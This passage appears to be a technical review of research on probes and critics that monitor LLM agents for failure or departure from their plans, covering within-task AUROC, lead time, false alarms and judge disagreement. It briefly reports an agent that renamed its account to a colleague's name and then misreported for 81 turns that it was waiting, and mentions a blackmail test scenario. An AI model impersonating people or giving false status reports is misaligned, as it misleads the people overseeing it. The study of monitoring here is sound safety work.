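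Even 72% would not show that the probe detects the plan's influence, because holding the step fixed does not control for any other difference between runs. The HotpotQA study also compared states at the same step, and most of the correlation of −0.35 it found at step 4 reflected what the agents had read. Runs that retrieved similar text had similar hidden states and behaved consistently. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for the similarity of the retrieved text, the correlation was 0.09 and no longer significant.

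In the ALFWorld data, each of the 80 states at a step comes from a different task, so every same-step pair compares two different tasks. A probe could order many of these pairs correctly just by detecting which tasks tend to have a higher plan signal. Ruling this out requires several runs of the same task.

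## Task difficulty and other things a failure probe can read

Several public data sets record the same agent attempting the same task many times, and researchers have used them to test whether a probe can predict that a run will fail.

As the knife runs showed, an agent can stray from its plan and succeed, or follow a bad plan and fail. The two are also labelled differently. A benchmark usually scores task completion at the end of a run, so every step of that run gets the same label, whereas an off-plan action happens at a particular step and someone has to judge it against the plan. A probe that predicted failure would be useful to an operator, but its success would not show that the plan's influence had faded.

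### A score of 0.989 on household tasks

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports some of the highest scores for predicting failure from hidden states. Its researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, as a ReAct agent in ALFWorld and trained linear probes to predict a run's failure three steps in advance. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.989, far above both a baseline using only the agent's behaviour and probes trained on random projections of the hidden states or on permuted labels. After the step index was removed linearly, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer.

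The probes also worked on new data. AUROC averaged 0.99 on task types missing from the training data, 0.88 to 0.91 on two fresh collections of runs with new random seeds, and 0.88 to 0.90 on about 970 runs from a separate part of ALFWorld. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave similar results to Qwen, at 0.97 to 0.98. AUROC did not fall on new task types but fell by about 0.1 on fresh runs, which is odd because a new task type ought to be the harder test. Something specific to the original collection may have raised the headline score.

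None of these tests distinguishes signs of failure from signs of a difficult task. The abstract reports no comparison between successful and failed runs of the same task, but it does report that a probe could identify the agent's task from the hidden states with a balanced accuracy of 83.4%. A probe tested on new task types can't rely on memorised failure rates for each type, but it could still rely on signs of difficulty that many tasks share, such as a long list of places to search.

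The researchers also compared the probe directions for different kinds of failure and found cosine similarities of at least 0.79. They take this as evidence of a single "about-to-fail" direction in the hidden states. A direction that tracked task difficulty could give the same result, because a difficult task can make an agent fail in several ways.

### Comparing runs of the same task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, by Mohsen EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues at North Carolina State University, is the most thorough test of this problem. They score a predictor on pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, by the same model on the same task. The resulting *within-task AUROC* is calculated like the within-step AUROC, but with comparisons grouped by task instead of by step. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails provide no pairs,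 so the score excludes them.

Their example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. One agent attempted two bugs in the web framework Django ten times each. It fixed one bug nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the easier task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the harder one 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, although its scores depend only on the task. Its AUROC within each task is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

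When a data set has hundreds of tasks, very few of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare runs of the same task. In the data sets that EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs of different tasks or runs by different models. The table gives their results for 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent, with three Llama 3 models. The trajectory predictors use observable features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error messages and repetition.

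| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Text of the bug report and name of the repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The failure rate in the top row is an *oracle*, because an operator facing a new task would not know it. It shows how high a pooled score can get from difficulty alone, but not how much of any particular probe's score comes from difficulty. The predictor based on the bug report is more realistic, and its pooled score here is modest. On LiveClawBench, a data set with 17 models, a predictor using the benchmark's own difficulty rating and subject area reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, which was 0.134 higher than that of the predictor that monitored the run.

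When calculating the oracle for the pooled score, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues leave out the run they are scoring, so that its own outcome cannot help to predict it. Doing the same within a task would give an AUROC of 0. If a task fails in three runs out of ten, for example, a failed run has two failures among the other nine and a successful run has three, so the successful run would always get a higher predicted chance of failure. For the within-task score, they therefore use the average over all of the task's runs, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

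They also tested monitors built by other researchers. EarlyEval, which predicts failure early in a run, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken its first action. Its within-task score at that point was necessarily 0.500, because runs of the same task did not yet differ. Between one and five steps into the run, its within-task scores stayed between 0.45 and 0.52.

### Hidden states against three measures of length

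Hidden states might contain signs of failure that don't show in observable behaviour. To test this, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used recordings from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). In these recordings, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. The recordings include the exact tokens the models processed, so EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues could run the same tokens through the models again and collect the hidden states.

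The researchers cut each run after the agent's first, third, fifth or tenth turn and took the hidden state of the last token it had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. A logistic probe used each 2,048-dimensional vector to predict whether the run would fail. They grouped the folds by task and chose the penalty strength using only the training data. Because of memory limits, they excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens, which left 142 tasks with mixed outcomes for Laguna, compared with 174 for Qwen.

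The within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for multiple tests, one of Qwen's 16 combinations of turn and layer remained significant, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none of Laguna's did.

Three controls help to interpret these low scores. The probe reached 1.000 when the researchers gave it a feature that encoded the outcome, so the program could find a signal. It stayed near chance with random noise as input or with shuffled labels. The positive control would catch a broken program, but it is too easy to show that the probe could find a faint pattern spread over 2,048 dimensions.

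The researchers also calculated how large an effect they could have detected. For Laguna, the standard error of the within-task AUROC was 0.0193. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true AUROC must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.054, from 0.5. They would therefore probably have detected a true AUROC of 0.56, but could easily have missed one of 0.53. The calculation covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs, and doesn't show how well a differently trained probe would do.

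The study's length baseline, which uses only the token position and the number of turns, had a higher pooled AUROC than the probes. It led the best Laguna probe by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Yet its within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503. After one turn, the length of the text depends largely on the length of the bug report, which is the same for every run of a task, so length can help distinguish between tasks but is of little use for distinguishing between runs of the same task.

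A probe on the hidden states predicted the length with an R² of up to 0.98 and identified the software repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. A pooled failure probe could therefore use both the length and the repository to estimate difficulty.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of stopping agents early, reports that hidden states predict failure better than behaviour alone does early in the run. Without a within-task comparison, this advantage could come from a better estimate of the task's difficulty, because a hidden state reflects the whole task description, whereas a record of one or two actions contains little of it.

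### Later in the run and in weaker models

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found two conditions under which runs of the same task become easier to tell apart. Both findings come from observable behaviour, so they may not hold for hidden states.

The signal grew as the run progressed. In the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs, all at least ten turns long, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In the recordings used for the hidden-state probes, behaviour scored near chance in the first ten turns and 0.656 over complete runs.

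Some of this is unavoidable because all runs of a task have the same history before the first action, so the model computes the same hidden state in each. No probe can distinguish the runs until the model, which chooses its words partly at random, writes something different in one of them. Even then, a small early difference, such as opening one file before another, may not affect the outcome.

But reading more turns did not help in every data set. For 67,074 runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from two turns to twenty. The pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67, which on its own might have looked like modest but real evidence about the runs.

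Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC was −0.662. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Within the Llama family, the score after ten turns fell from 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

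The individual LiveClawBench scores are imprecise because the data set has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. With roughly three runs per task, an uninformative predictor's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the scores of the two strongest models are compatible with chance. The weakest model's score is far above chance, unless that model had unusually few tasks with mixed outcomes. The models also differ in more than capability, and EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues treat the correlation only as an association. One plausible explanation is that weak agents often fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a command that does nothing, while a strong agent's failure may look like competent work until the final test.

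Given these two conditions, the near-perfect scores in *Goal-Drift Probes* and the near-chance scores on SWE-bench can both be correct. The ALFWorld agent used a 7-billion-parameter model, and its probe predicted failure three steps ahead. The SWE-bench probes used stronger models and the first ten turns of runs that typically lasted 40 to 55 steps. An ALFWorld agent three steps from failing may already have been stuck for a long time, which would leave a clear trace in its history. The SWE-bench scores also compare runs of the same task, while the ALFWorld abstract doesn't indicate that its scores do.

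The researchers could fairly easily check how much of the ALFWorld score remains when task difficulty is held constant. They would run the agent about ten times on each task and score the existing probe within each task that has both successes and failures. They would not need new runs if their fresh collections already contain repeated attempts at the same tasks. A within-task AUROC of 0.9 would show that the probe detects failing runs in this setting. If it were near 0.5, the probe would give an operator little more information than a list of difficult tasks.

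### What remains after removing difficulty

A probe trained on many tasks is likely to learn task difficulty, because that is the easiest way to reduce its errors. It may not pick up weaker signs of how the run is going, even if the hidden states contain them. A within-task AUROC near 0.5 therefore means that this probe is useless for comparing runs of the same task, but another probe might do better.

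Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this on 128 mathematics problems, with 256 solutions to each written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. An earlier study had reported that a probe could predict from a solution's first four tokens whether it would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut rebuilt that probe as closely as possible and got 0.849. The same probe scored only 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527) when comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, on the 22 problems that had enough of both. This within-problem score stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

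After four tokens, the model has barely begun its solution, so the hidden state can contain little besides the problem. The pooled score also fell quickly as the model wrote more, to 0.586 after 16 tokens and about 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Bulut concludes that the probe was reading lingering information about the problem text, which faded as the text moved further back. Scoring each solution only by how often the other 255 solutions to the same problem were right gave 0.981 on the same pooled data.

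Bulut then subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe, so that the probe couldn't use average differences between problems. This is the counterpart of subtracting the average at each step. The within-problem AUROC was still at chance after 4 tokens (0.490), rose to 0.556 after 32, and then fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. So the hidden states contained some information about the individual solution, but on average very little.

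Three of the 22 problems were exceptions to the average. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, the probes for these three reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. In two of the three, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones, because the model sometimes answered straight away without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning is a distinctive kind of failure that is visible from the first words. But the three problems contained only 84 of the 2,178 wrong solutions, and Bulut did this analysis after seeing the main results. For agents, it suggests looking for specific failures that start early, since a general failure score may miss them.

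Other work has found the same gap between pooled and within-question scores. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), the AUROC for predicting correct answers dropped sharply across several models and benchmarks once the researchers compared only solutions to the same question.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a result that goes against the trend. It studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. On 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, hidden states taken before the answer gave an AUROC of 0.740. The confidence interval is wide (0.636 to 0.831), but its lower end is well above chance. A baseline using the model's output probabilities and question features ordered only 52% of the pairs correctly. Across questions, the hidden states added only about 0.05 to a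 baseline that included question features. Hidden states can therefore provide a useful signal within questions even when they add little to the pooled score.

#### When each task has only one run

Many data sets, including Mehta and Datta's, have no repeated runs. The best substitute is to build a baseline from everything known about the task before the run starts, then test whether the hidden states improve on it.

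In a test Bulut specified in advance for two small models, a baseline using the problem's difficulty level and topic, five simple measures of its text, and the model's identity predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measures of the model's internal state and output over the first 512 tokens raised this to 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no clear benefit but did not rule out a fairly large one.

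Bulut notes that a probe on the hidden state before the model begins to write would have been a stronger baseline. For an ALFWorld agent, this would be the state at the end of the first prompt, which reflects the task and the room but none of the agent's actions. A probe at step 10 would have to beat a probe on that state to show that it had learned anything from the run. For the plan signal, the same baseline would show how much of the difference between tasks a monitor could have predicted at the start.

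### Predicting the state of a program

Silva and colleagues trained linear probes to detect more specific outcomes than failure. They saved and tested a coding agent's program after every edit, and the probes classified whether the current program could be parsed, passed all its tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or had broken a test that used to pass. The data included 22,714 runs of 1,231 tasks, with no task in more than one split. The AUROC for passing all tests reached 0.83, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

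They also trained probes to predict these properties up to 50 steps ahead. The predictions were better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead, a limit the researchers call the agent's *latent programming horizon*. They argue that the hidden states represent programs the agent has yet to write. If they are right, this would be encouraging for early warning, which requires this kind of information about the future.

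Neither shuffling labels nor splitting by task rules out simpler explanations for a probe's success at predicting a program's future state. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits. The program ten steps from now is therefore often identical to the current one, and a probe that reads the current state will predict the future state quite well. The step number also helps predict the label. A bug-fixing task starts with a program that fails its tests, so "passes all tests" is always false early in the run and can only become true later.

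Task difficulty probably matters less for how far ahead the probes can predict. Difficulty stays the same throughout a run, so a probe that relied on it should predict the outcome 40 steps ahead about as well as 5 steps ahead. The observed decline with distance fits better with labels that persist until the next edit, or with real anticipation. Testing the probes only on cases where an edit changes the label between now and the predicted step could separate these two explanations, because simply predicting the current label would be wrong every time.

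EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues found within-task scores near 0.51 in part of the same recordings. This does not contradict the 0.83, because they predicted the final outcome from the first ten turns, while Silva and colleagues mostly made predictions about the program as it stood at any point in the run. A hidden state may well contain the result of the tests the agent has just run but little information about how the run will end.

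### Consistency and confidence

An agent that behaves consistently across runs can still be wrong. In their HotpotQA study, Mehta and Datta also tested whether similar hidden states across runs of the same question indicated correct answers. Similarity averaged 0.903 for 62 questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly giving the same answer, but the difference was not significant. A monitor using three partial runs predicted which questions would have variable runs with an average AUROC of 0.81, but an operator could not have used it to find the wrong answers.

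Mehta and Datta also trained linear probes to predict whether individual runs would give the right answer, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. They attribute the low scores to correctness depending mostly on the question. All ten runs were right for 64 of the 100 questions and all ten were wrong for 23, so only 13 questions had mixed outcomes. That left little to learn about individual runs, but it doesn't explain why the probes failed to pick up difficulty, which should have given them a good pooled score. The 100 questions may have been too few for the probes to learn what makes a question hard. When a probe scores well, difficulty is therefore an explanation to test for, but not every probe will pick it up.

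A probe may also be reading the model's confidence in its next token. An operator with access to the output probabilities can get this information without hidden states. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's performance confidence accounts for. The probe predicted the model's *loss* on each token, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514, and it fell to 0.289 after controlling for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the length of the hidden-state vector. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

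Output confidence could explain a much smaller share of a probe's performance when the probe predicts agent failure rather than token loss. Token loss is calculated from the model's output probabilities, so it should be closely related to confidence. An agent's failure depends on what happens over many steps, and a model can be very confident while it repeats a useless command. Still, including a confidence baseline adds little compute, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

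The signal that remained after the control also varied between similar models. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model kept a clear signal, but the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models did not. A monitor that works on one model may therefore fail on a larger one from the same family.

Finally, a probe may detect the agent's situation without predicting what the agent will do in it. Fomin, David and LeVi report three negative results on this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*. They tested whether a model's internal states could be used to identify harmful text or tool use before the model produced it, using three model families and settings that included a blackmail scenario. In plan monitoring, an agent that planned to take a knife from a drawer might find the drawer locked. Agents may often leave their plans at such moments, and a probe that detected the moment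 would then score well even if it carried no information about how this particular agent would respond.

A probe on the last prompt token can at best estimate the probability that the next action will be off-plan. The model computes the hidden state at that token from the history alone, before it chooses an action. If it chose ten times from the same history and three of the actions were off-plan, all ten would share one hidden state, so the probe could estimate the 30% rate but not identify which three. A second language model reading the same history could try to estimate that rate too, which makes it a natural baseline for any claim that the hidden states add information.

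## Lead time: what makes a prediction an early warning

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks states that a researcher collected and labelled after the runs ended. But an operator sees one state at a time and has to decide at each step whether to intervene. Premise 4 of the early-warning argument is about the operator's situation, and requires the plan signal to fade before the agent goes off-plan, without fading equally in runs that stay on plan.

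### Alarms, misses and false alarms

A monitor needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. With the plan signal, the alarm in run i goes off at Aᵢ, the first step at which the signal falls below the threshold. If the agent's first off-plan action comes at step Dᵢ, the lead time is

Lᵢ = Dᵢ − Aᵢ.

If the signal falls below 0.05 at step 4 and the agent goes off-plan at step 9, the lead time is five steps. A lead time of zero may still be useful, because the monitor reads the hidden state before the agent acts and could hold back that action. But getting a person involved takes longer, so an operator might count an alarm as timely only if it comes at least two or three steps before the agent goes off-plan.

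A miss is a deviation without a timely alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm in a run that never deviates. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 makes alarms earlier and misses rarer, but also causes more false alarms. Lead time therefore means little by itself, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead times and misses almost nothing.

False alarms should be counted per run as well as per step, because a small per-step rate adds up over a run. If a monitor fires wrongly at 5% of steps and the errors are independent, about 64% of 20-step runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) contain at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so fewer runs contain one, but the operator still has to deal with every cluster.

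An alarm can also come long before the end of a run and still be too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An alarm halfway through the wait would have come about 40 turns before the run ended, but after both mistakes. It would have been a diagnosis, which could have saved the remaining turns but not prevented the renaming.

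### The 4.45-step result

In the first version of the plan study, Mehta and Datta claimed that their probe fired an average of 4.45 steps before the first off-plan action, with a median of five steps. They also wrote that it fired before that action in 74.2% of the 31 runs that deviated (23 runs).

The revised version gives the same figures but a different account of how they were obtained. Mehta and Datta now say that they measured the plan signal itself, by replay pairing across all the sampled layers, and recorded when it first fell below 0.05, without using the trained probe. They call the result a "retrospective diagnostic".

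The correction matters because the probe would not fire at the same steps. It estimates the signal only at layer 32, where the signal is larger than the average over layers and would usually take longer to fall below 0.05. The probe also makes errors, and one low estimate is enough to trigger an alarm. The figure of 4.45 steps is therefore not evidence of how early the probe would warn.

The definition of a deviation changed too. In the first version, a run deviated when the judge model's score for agreement with the plan fell below 0.3; in the revised version, the threshold is 0.5. The revised version also names a different judge model, Claude Opus 4.6. A higher threshold and a different judge should normally pick out different runs and different first deviations, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the figures stayed the same. There was probably only one analysis, which the first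 version described wrongly.

The analysis is retrospective because it starts from runs already known to have deviated. If all 80 ALFWorld runs went through the judge, 49 never scored below 0.5, and Mehta and Datta do not report when the signal crossed 0.05 in those runs.

The signal probably fell below 0.05 early in many of the runs. By the fifth step, its average over all 80 runs is about 0.027. Since the signal cannot be negative, at most 43 runs could still be at 0.05 or above, and only if the other 37 were almost exactly zero. If the runs were spread evenly around the average, nearly all would be below 0.05, whether or not they later deviated.

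#### An alarm that fires in every run

In the extreme case, the signal crosses 0.05 at the same early step in all 80 runs, so the alarm works only as a timer. It could still precede 23 of the 31 deviations by several steps, because most deviations happen later in the run. The table compares this case with an invented one in which the signal crosses 0.05 in only five of the 49 runs without a deviation.

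| | Signal crosses in every run | Signal crosses in few on-plan runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating runs, alarm in time | 23 | 23 |
| Deviating runs, alarm too late | 8 | 8 |
| Runs without a deviation, false alarm | 49 | 5 |
| Total alarms | 80 | 36 |
| **Share of alarms that are timely** | **29%** | **64%** |

The published figures could be identical in both cases, even though the first alarm is useless and the second might be useful. The timer would look even better if it went off right after the plan, because it would precede nearly all 31 deviations and have a longer average lead time. Up to 39% of its alarms would be timely, because 39% of the runs deviate.

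The average lead time has another weakness. Lead times are whole numbers of steps, and no whole number divided by 23 rounds to 4.45, but 138 steps divided by 31 runs does. So the average seems to cover all 31 deviating runs, including the eight in which the signal did not cross first. An average of this kind is just the difference between two other averages:

mean(Dᵢ − Aᵢ) = mean(Dᵢ) − mean(Aᵢ).

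The average lead time is the same however the crossings are paired with the deviations. Suppose the signals in two runs cross at steps 3 and 6, and the deviations come at steps 8 and 13. The lead times are 5 and 7, which average 6. If we swap the crossings, the lead times become 2 and 10, which also average 6. An average of 4.45 steps would therefore be the same even if fading in each run were unrelated to that run's deviation.

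The paired runs that Mehta and Datta already have could settle most of this. The crossing steps of the other 49 runs would give the number of false alarms. The baseline would be a timer that goes off at a fixed step. For the same number of false alarms, the signal has to catch more deviations than the timer or catch them earlier.

An even stricter test would compare runs at the same step. Among the runs still on plan at step 4, the researcher compares those whose signal has crossed 0.05 with those whose signal has not. If fading is a warning, a larger share of the runs that have crossed should deviate over the next five steps. A timer could not produce this difference, because all the runs are at the same step, but task difficulty could. If nearly every signal has crossed by step 5, few uncrossed runs will remain for comparison at later steps, which would show that the threshold is no use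 as an alarm.

### Information from the future

A test of early warning is also flawed if it gives the predictor information that no operator would have. Researchers often test a predictor at a fraction of each run, such as the first 25%, but an operator watching a live run can't tell when a quarter of it is over. A run of 40 turns is cut at turn 10 and a run of 80 turns at turn 20, so the predictor can infer a run's full length from the number of visible turns. If failed runs tend to be longer, it can use that length to spot them.

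*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* measures how the choice of cutoff affects Automata, a predictor that reduces a run to transitions between a small number of states. Automata had a pooled AUROC of 0.630 when each run was cut at 25% of its length, and 0.566 when every run was cut at a fixed turn that showed it about as much of each run. The final length of the run alone scored 0.614. Cutting at a fixed number of tokens gave 0.571, so measuring in turns rather than tokens does not explain the drop.

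At the 25% mark, the predictor's advantage over chance was 0.130, but about half of that (0.064) came from information not yet available at that point in the run. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues therefore place all their checkpoints at absolute turn counts. For the same reason, they excluded runs that were too long for their hidden-state probes instead of truncating them.

With fixed checkpoints, waiting also means that some runs end before the monitor can give a warning. Runs of the same task become easier to tell apart as they go on, as the last section described, but of the 79,929 SWE-agent runs that reached two turns, only 35,554 reached twenty. A monitor that becomes reliable only at turn 20 gives no warning in the other runs, and a score computed only on runs that reached turn 20 leaves those misses out.

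### A robot monitor with a high score and frequent alarms

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a good ranking does not guarantee a usable alarm. It applies linear probes to OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot-arm movements. In simulation, covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

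The paper defines "early warning" narrowly, counting a step as positive if it falls within the 15 steps before a logged failure, such as dropping an object or making no further progress. If none of these occurs, the time limit counts as the moment of failure. On failed episodes with the covered image, the probe at layer 16 separated these steps from the others with an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the robot's chosen actions varied under small changes to the image scored 0.496.

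A step counter would have been a harder baseline to beat, because all the episodes in this test failed and the steps just before failure tend to be late ones. Where the time limit marks the failure, they are always the last ones. The test episodes also reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training episodes. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and claim only that the probe can separate the steps in retrospect, not that it predicts failure in new episodes. On episodes where the camera image jittered instead, the same probe scored 0.689.

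Even in this favourable test, precision (the share of flagged steps that were truly positive) was low. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds, was 0.352. A random ranking would have scored lower, but on average about two in three flagged steps lay outside the 15-step window.

To turn the scores into an alarm, Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with an unaltered image. In those same episodes, the layer-16 probe raised a new warning 3.32 times per episode. The warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps, but a person responding to each one would still have to do so about three times per episode. Some of these warnings may have been correct, because the robot failed 43 of 100 episodes with an unaltered image. Counting the warnings separately for failed and successful episodes would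 show how many were false.

### Marking the first off-plan step

Lead time also depends on where someone marks the deviation. Moving the mark three steps later adds three steps of lead time, even though the monitor has not changed.

The plan study marks a deviation at the first low score from a single judge model, so occasional errors by the judge can affect the result. If the judge wrongly gave low scores to 2% of on-plan steps, and these errors were independent, it would find a deviation in 29% of 17-step runs where the agent never left its plan. That would be about 23 out of 80 such runs, not far from the 31 that the judge found. The real error rate may be much lower, but a second judge or a human reader would have to check it.

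Judges often disagree about where a run goes wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave four OpenAI models 57 runs of a programming agent, 47 of them failures, and asked for the first mistake in each. Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were near-duplicates and agreed on 52 runs. The next most similar pair chose exactly the same step, or both reported no mistake, in only 21. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. The plan judge could be more reliable than this, because judging whether an action matches a written plan may be easier than finding the first mistake in a long debugging session.

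#### Restarting from intermediate steps

To check the judges' answers, Shen and colleagues rebuilt the agent's situation at many points of each failed run and let the agent carry on from there repeatedly. The share of these continuations that succeed estimates the *prefix value*

V(hₜ) = the chance of success, given the history hₜ and the remaining steps.

A mistake should lower V. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, nine of 32 continuations started just before step 6 succeeded, while none of the 32 started just after it did. At that step, the agent ran an ordinary search that led it to the wrong part of the code.

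V did not drop at 66% of the steps the judges marked. The judges named the step with the largest drop in only seven of their 188 answers on failed runs, and 43 of the 162 steps they marked came after the agent's chances were close to zero. An alarm could therefore come before the marked step and still be too late to help.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how restarting the agent at different points would affect its expected success. Restarting where a fresh attempt had clearly better prospects than continuing raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the points the judges labelled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08, and always restarting at step 10 lowered it by 0.07. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the measured restart points, because it assumes that an operator using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed.

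Prefix values take a lot of computation to estimate, at an average of 331 continuations per failed run, and they often don't identify a single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success declined over several steps. When the researchers simulated their full procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. They consider the *point of no return*, after which the chance of success stays below a small limit, to be more robust. It would also be a natural deadline for an early warning.

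#### Labels with an error limit

In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) used similar continuations to label the training data for linear probes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as an agent for ALFWorld and for ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. From each step, they let the agent finish the task several times and used the average final reward as that step's reward, r.

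They then used *conformal prediction*, a method that compares a new value with a calibration set of known cases, to decide when a reward is low enough to count as failure. For a calibration set of n successful steps, the comparison gives

p_success = (1 + number of successful steps with a reward of r or less) / (1 + n).

A second value, p_failure, is calculated similarly from the number of failing steps with a reward of r or more. Suppose the new step has r = 0.2, and all 19 successful steps in the calibration set have higher rewards. Then p_success is 1/20, or 0.05. If seven of 19 failing steps have a reward of at least 0.2, p_failure is 8/20, or 0.4. With both limits set at 0.1, the step is labelled "failure" because its reward would be unusual for a successful step but not for a failing one. A step that fits both groups or neither gets no label.

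If new steps come from the same distribution as the calibration steps, the method has at most a 10% chance of labelling a successful step "failure" and at most a 10% chance of labelling a failing step "success". Most of the "failure" labels could still be wrong when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 steps are failing, the method may label up to 95 of the 950 successful steps "failure", compared with at most 50 correct "failure" labels.

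Kaur and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step and layer, so no probe could gain accuracy from the step index. In ALFWorld, the probes on the four reported layers were between 60% and 95% accurate from step 2 to step 10. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test set of only 20 states per step. Accuracy was highest at step 2, when the agent had barely begun. At that step the probes were probably recognising difficult tasks, since these have a low expected reward from the start.

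Kaur and colleagues also tried to use the probed directions to improve the agent. At step 3 of each ScienceWorld run, they added a small vector to the hidden states, pointing from those of failing runs towards those of successful runs. Accuracy rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.8% to 6.8% for three more resource-intensive methods, and they describe the result as preliminary. With at most 525 test tasks, the gain is about six tasks or fewer. The experiment does not test an alarm, because they added the vector at step 3 whether or not a probe had detected a problem.

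#### Origin, symptom and departure from the plan

In a failed run, the visible symptom can appear long after the fault that led to it. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had a human label for the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin earlier than the human did. A monitor that fired between those two points would count as early only by the human's label. The model's annotations may contain errors, but some of the difference comes from how the origin was defined, because the human annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

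None of these labels marks a departure from the plan. Prefix values and step rewards measure the chance of success, which can fall while the agent follows a bad plan exactly. The rule-based check that Oota and colleagues used comes closer because it compares the agent's actions with the steps of its written plan. If the plan is to wash a tomato and then heat it, but the agent heats it first, the check can mark the action that broke the order.

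Omissions are harder to date. If the agent never washes the tomato, each action may look acceptable when it happens, because the agent could still go back to the sink. The omission is certain only when the run ends. A researcher who then marks an earlier step as the deviation is using knowledge of what happened later, and the lead time depends on which step they choose.

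## Whether acting on the warning helps

Premise 5 of the early-warning argument is that the operator's response to a timely alarm improves the outcome. An accurate prediction does not guarantee this, because the response may disrupt an agent that was doing well, or the agent may be unable to use it.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this with a critic, a second language model that reads an agent's run and predicts whether it will fail. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model as the critic on 7,636 steps from HotpotQA and GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. On tasks outside its training data, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

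The critic could interrupt an agent up to three times per run. With *rollback*, the program undid the last action and let the agent try again. With *append*, the program kept the action but sent the agent a message warning that it would probably fail. Vasudev and colleagues tried both methods with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities. The table compares success without the critic to success with the best of these four variants.

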